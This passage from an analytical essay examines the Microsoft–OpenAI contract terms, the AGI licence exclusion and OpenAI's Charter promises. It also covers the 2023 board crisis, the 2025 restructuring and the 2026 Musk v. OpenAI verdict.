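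*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, July 2026) is most likely a late account of the April amendment. Malik writes that the companies "have revised their partnership again", but every change listed in the article matches the April terms, including the non-exclusive licence through 2032 and the capped payments through 2030. A prospectus for a public sale of OpenAI's shares would normally describe such an important contract in more detail, but the company's filing, covered in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race* (2026), was confidential.

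### Two hypothetical systems

Two imagined systems illustrate the effect of these changes. One is very good at breaking into computer networks but cannot do most jobs, so it is dangerous but not AGI. The other outperforms people at most economically valuable work but costs so much to run that it could not generate $100 billion in profits. The table shows whether Microsoft would have a licence to use each system, assuming OpenAI had made it for release.

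| Terms | Dangerous system short of AGI | System that meets the AGI definition but not the profit test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public text of 2023 | Probably yes. OpenAI excluded only AGI, but did not say that the licence covered every lesser model. | No, once the board determined that OpenAI had attained AGI. |
| Contract of 2023, as WIRED reported it | Yes, through 2030 according to The Information. | Yes. OpenAI could not withhold the system until it also reached sufficient AGI. |
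| October 2025 agreement | Yes, through 2032. | Yes, through 2032, with "appropriate safety guardrails", even if the panel verified AGI. |
| April 2026 amendment | Yes, through 2032, but not exclusively. | Yes, through 2032, but not exclusively. OpenAI announced no exception for AGI. |

The Information's account of the 2023 contract gives the same answers as WIRED's. If the profit figure defined AGI, the expensive system would not count, so Microsoft would keep its licence.

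Microsoft would have lost one of the two systems only under the public text of 2023, and only the one that met the definition of AGI. None of the four sets of terms would have let OpenAI withhold the hacking system just because it was dangerous.

If the board had stretched the definition of AGI to cover the hacking system, Microsoft would have had a good case in court, because a system that could not do most jobs would plainly fail OpenAI's own definition. Under the contract that WIRED described, OpenAI would also have had to persuade Microsoft that the system could generate about $100 billion in profits. Elon Musk's lawyers did read the term broadly. In a complaint that appears in HackerNoon's *OpenAI Sued by Elon Musk for Violating Non-Profit Charter*, they suggested that Q*, then an unreleased OpenAI project, might already be AGI, and objected that the board had made no such finding.

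## Did the deal fit the promises in OpenAI's Charter?

In April 2018, fifteen months before Microsoft first invested, OpenAI published its Charter to guide its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI wrote there that it expected to need "substantial resources", so taking an investor's money did not break the Charter. But the terms of Microsoft's investment are hard to reconcile with three of the Charter's promises. Stein-Perlman never made this comparison. It is based on the Charter's wording and on what the companies, the courts and the press have disclosed about the contract.

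### Harm and concentrated power

In the Charter, OpenAI promised not to help anyone use AI or AGI in ways that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". This covers every model that Microsoft had a right to use, so excluding AGI from the licence could satisfy only part of the promise.

OpenAI could hardly keep the promise about harm if it had no right to withhold a particular model. Under the arrangement Brockman described in 2019, it could have refused to license a model good at designing pathogens. If Microsoft had a licence to everything short of AGI, OpenAI could only have trusted Microsoft to be careful, objected through the joint Deployment Safety Board, or not built the model.

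The promise about power is vaguer, because OpenAI did not explain when a concentration of power becomes undue. The AGI exclusion helped OpenAI keep this promise by reserving the most powerful technology for the nonprofit. The licence gave a second company access to pre-AGI models, but its exclusivity kept out everyone else. GeekWire reports that in October 2020 Microsoft's executives discussed a perception that Microsoft was "effectively owning" OpenAI. The October 2025 agreement fitted the promise less well because it extended Microsoft's rights past AGI. The end of exclusivity in April 2026 made the deal fit somewhat better.

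### The duty to humanity

OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own. OpenAI promised to "minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders" that could get in the way of broad benefit.

The cap on investors' profits was the main protection against such conflicts. In a July 2019 email quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". Hood also expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure, where the cap did not apply, than from its investment.

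Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its own shareholders and that it had negotiated the best deal it could get. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* describes an April 2022 email in which Nadella worried that OpenAI would overtake Microsoft as Microsoft had once overtaken IBM. The article concludes that Microsoft invested to survive, not to support the nonprofit's mission. That is probably right, but the Charter bound OpenAI, not Microsoft, and an investor's selfish motives are a problem only if the investor influences OpenAI's decisions.

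There is some evidence of such influence. In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, and told him "sooner is best". OpenAI launched a paid subscription on 1 February. But Altman had his own reason to hurry, because OpenAI was short of computing capacity and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The revenue target that Murati described is stronger evidence, since Altman had tied it to Microsoft's next investment.

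The AGI exclusion also created a conflict of interest. If the directors declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, the company could lose Microsoft's goodwill, and with it future money and computing power.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it was worried about a race to build AGI that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

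OpenAI would therefore have to stop up to two years before anyone built AGI. Microsoft's licence would still be fully in force then, because the AGI exclusion would not yet apply. Microsoft could go on selling products based on OpenAI's models and, if it held the weights, train those models further.

OpenAI's withdrawal would still help the other project, which would gain the help of OpenAI's researchers and lose a leading competitor. Microsoft would receive no new models, and the ones it had would soon fall behind. If Microsoft only kept selling existing products, the withdrawal would achieve much of what OpenAI intended. But if Microsoft used the weights to build more capable systems, it would replace OpenAI in the race. That became easier in October 2025, when Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI independently. By May 2026 it had launched three AI models of its own, according to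 The Next Web.

The contract may also have limited how OpenAI could assist another project. Microsoft's exclusive licence let OpenAI sell its own technology, but it's unclear whether OpenAI could have given its models to a competitor. Merging with the other project, the most complete form of assistance, would have needed Microsoft's approval under the 2019 terms. A clause suspending Microsoft's licence once OpenAI invoked the promise would have solved much of the problem, but neither company has announced one.

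### Whether the board could act against Microsoft

Microsoft's approval rights over Major Decisions also covered payments to investors and the dissolution of the company. Microsoft held 85% of the relevant vote, so the other investors could not outvote it. Michael Wetter, the Microsoft executive who testified about these rights, also said Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board.

Both statements can be true, because Microsoft could block a merger or a new corporate structure but could not order OpenAI to release a model, and the board did not need Microsoft's permission to dismiss the chief executive. Piedmont Exedra describes the rights more broadly, as a right to take part in major decisions that affected how Microsoft commercialised the technology. On that reading, the rights might have covered some product decisions.

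The directors also had trouble finding out what their company was doing, and they could not stop a launch they didn't know about, whatever their legal powers. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. Altman said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed it about the release.

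On Friday, 17 November 2023, the four board members other than Altman and Brockman voted unanimously to dismiss Altman as chief executive, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They relied partly on a report in which one of the four, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". They also removed Brockman from the board. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, told Microsoft of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of it.

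Microsoft responded within a day. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and his colleagues and was ready to register on Monday. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, including matching the shares employees stood to lose. On Sunday night Nadella publicly offered to hire Altman and key members of the team. Hundreds of employees said they would leave for Microsoft.

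On Tuesday, Altman texted with Microsoft about possible new directors. When he asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella answered "No". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called another a "strong no" and then a "strong strong no". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a board of Summers; Bret Taylor, a technology executive; and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed him.

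GeekWire calls Microsoft's part in choosing board members "something closer to a shadow veto". The description fits the candidates Microsoft rejected, but Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection. Altman had also invited Microsoft's opinion, while the remaining directors negotiated separately.

Legal scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) argue in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the mechanism meant to keep OpenAI accountable had lost to commercial interests. They write that "the board was out", which overlooks D'Angelo, who stayed on the board, but their main point is sound. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not hold the company together afterwards. Sutskever testified that he had voted to bring Altman back because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

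Microsoft's offer made it much easier for employees to threaten to leave, and its licence made the offer more attractive because they could expect to keep working with OpenAI's technology. Microsoft was not the only cause, since many employees were also loyal to Altman and had shares to lose if OpenAI collapsed.

The dispute of November 2023 also didn't directly test whether the board could withhold AGI from Microsoft. Altman and most of the staff opposed the board over his dismissal. They might have supported it against Microsoft, since keeping a valuable system for OpenAI could have made their shares worth more. The board would have been weakest if it had wanted to withhold a system from everyone, including OpenAI's customers.

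### The case for the deal

OpenAI's founders concluded early on that they could not build AGI with donations. Sutskever testified that by 2017 they knew they would "need a big computer" and were considering for-profit structures. He said Musk did not object to these structures but insisted on control. When OpenAI asked Microsoft in 2017 for far more computing power to train a system to play the video game Dota 2, a Microsoft executive called the cost "a non-starter". Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years. Microsoft later invested $13 billion and built supercomputers for OpenAI.

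Microsoft also risked losing the $10 billion it invested in 2023, Nadella testified. Microsoft did not run OpenAI, and the directors dismissed Altman without consulting it. OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology despite the exclusive licence, which Nadella understood to be integral to the nonprofit's mission.

These points are a good answer to the charge that OpenAI betrayed the Charter simply by taking Microsoft's money, but a weaker defence of the deal's particular terms. OpenAI's need for billions of dollars does not show that it had to give up the choice of which models to license, a choice Brockman had presented as part of the 2019 deal. OpenAI may have had no better offer by 2023, but the trial record does not settle whether it did.

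### What the nonprofit still controls

The October 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the new public benefit corporation and Microsoft with 27%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, not the size of its stake. While it holds them, it alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the corporation also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue new shares that carry a vote for directors.

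The Foundation's most direct power is over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the corporation's.

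*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, which criticised the original plan, calls the result much better than OpenAI's first proposal but weaker than the structure it replaced. At the time, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board. If these directors put the corporation first, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors means little. The Foundation also received the right to more shares if the corporation's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to favour speed over caution.

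Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the stakes are those of October 2025, a removal that the Foundation opposed would need the support of about 90% of the remaining shares. Microsoft could not remove a director alone, and the other investors, who held 47% of the company, could not do so without Microsoft.

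Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was at least an attempt to do so, though it failed. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, which gives Weissman's view some support. But the nonprofit's formal powers are real, and state officials can sue if the directors neglect them.

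The committee's power to halt a release probably doesn't extend to Microsoft. The agreement with California covers the practices of OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", and Microsoft is neither. The committee could stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and perhaps from delivering it to Microsoft, but the published terms give it no power over a model that Microsoft already holds.

### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

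Musk's lawsuit over whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose ended on a question of timing. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The verdict form, described by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit.

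The American Bazaar reports that the cut-off dates for the three counts ranged from August 2021 to August 2022. The court therefore did not decide whether the Microsoft deal breached a charitable trust or whether the terms agreed in 2023 served OpenAI's mission. The documents and testimony from the trial are still useful evidence.

The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Coverage from the time of the verdict doesn't show whether he did. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that such findings can rarely be appealed because the rule is usually clear. Murray and Andhov expect an appeal to depend on a narrow legal question, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should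 have known that OpenAI had changed.

State attorneys general can act independently of Musk's case. Aguilar and Bracy (July 2026) wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They belong to a coalition that campaigns against the restructuring, and they do not say what the investigation covers.

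### The Charter and the 2026 principles

The Charter still stands, though its legal force is limited. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), one condition of the restructuring is that the new corporation use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. California's agreement requires the corporation to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain welcomed this as a renewal of the promise to stop and assist, but pointed out that the promise is not in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. The attorneys general could still object if OpenAI ignored the conditions they set.

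OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), on 26 April 2026, the day before it and Microsoft announced their amended contract. Altman keeps the mission and makes a promise close to the Charter's, to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". He does not mention a primary fiduciary duty to humanity, conflicts of interest or a promise to stop competing. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could include a pause, but he does not say what would trigger it or commit OpenAI to helping a competitor finish first.

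Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That reading goes too far, because Altman does not withdraw the Charter, and OpenAI still had it on its website on 24 June 2026. But OpenAI now has two statements of principle, and only the older one contains the promise that would require it to give up the most.
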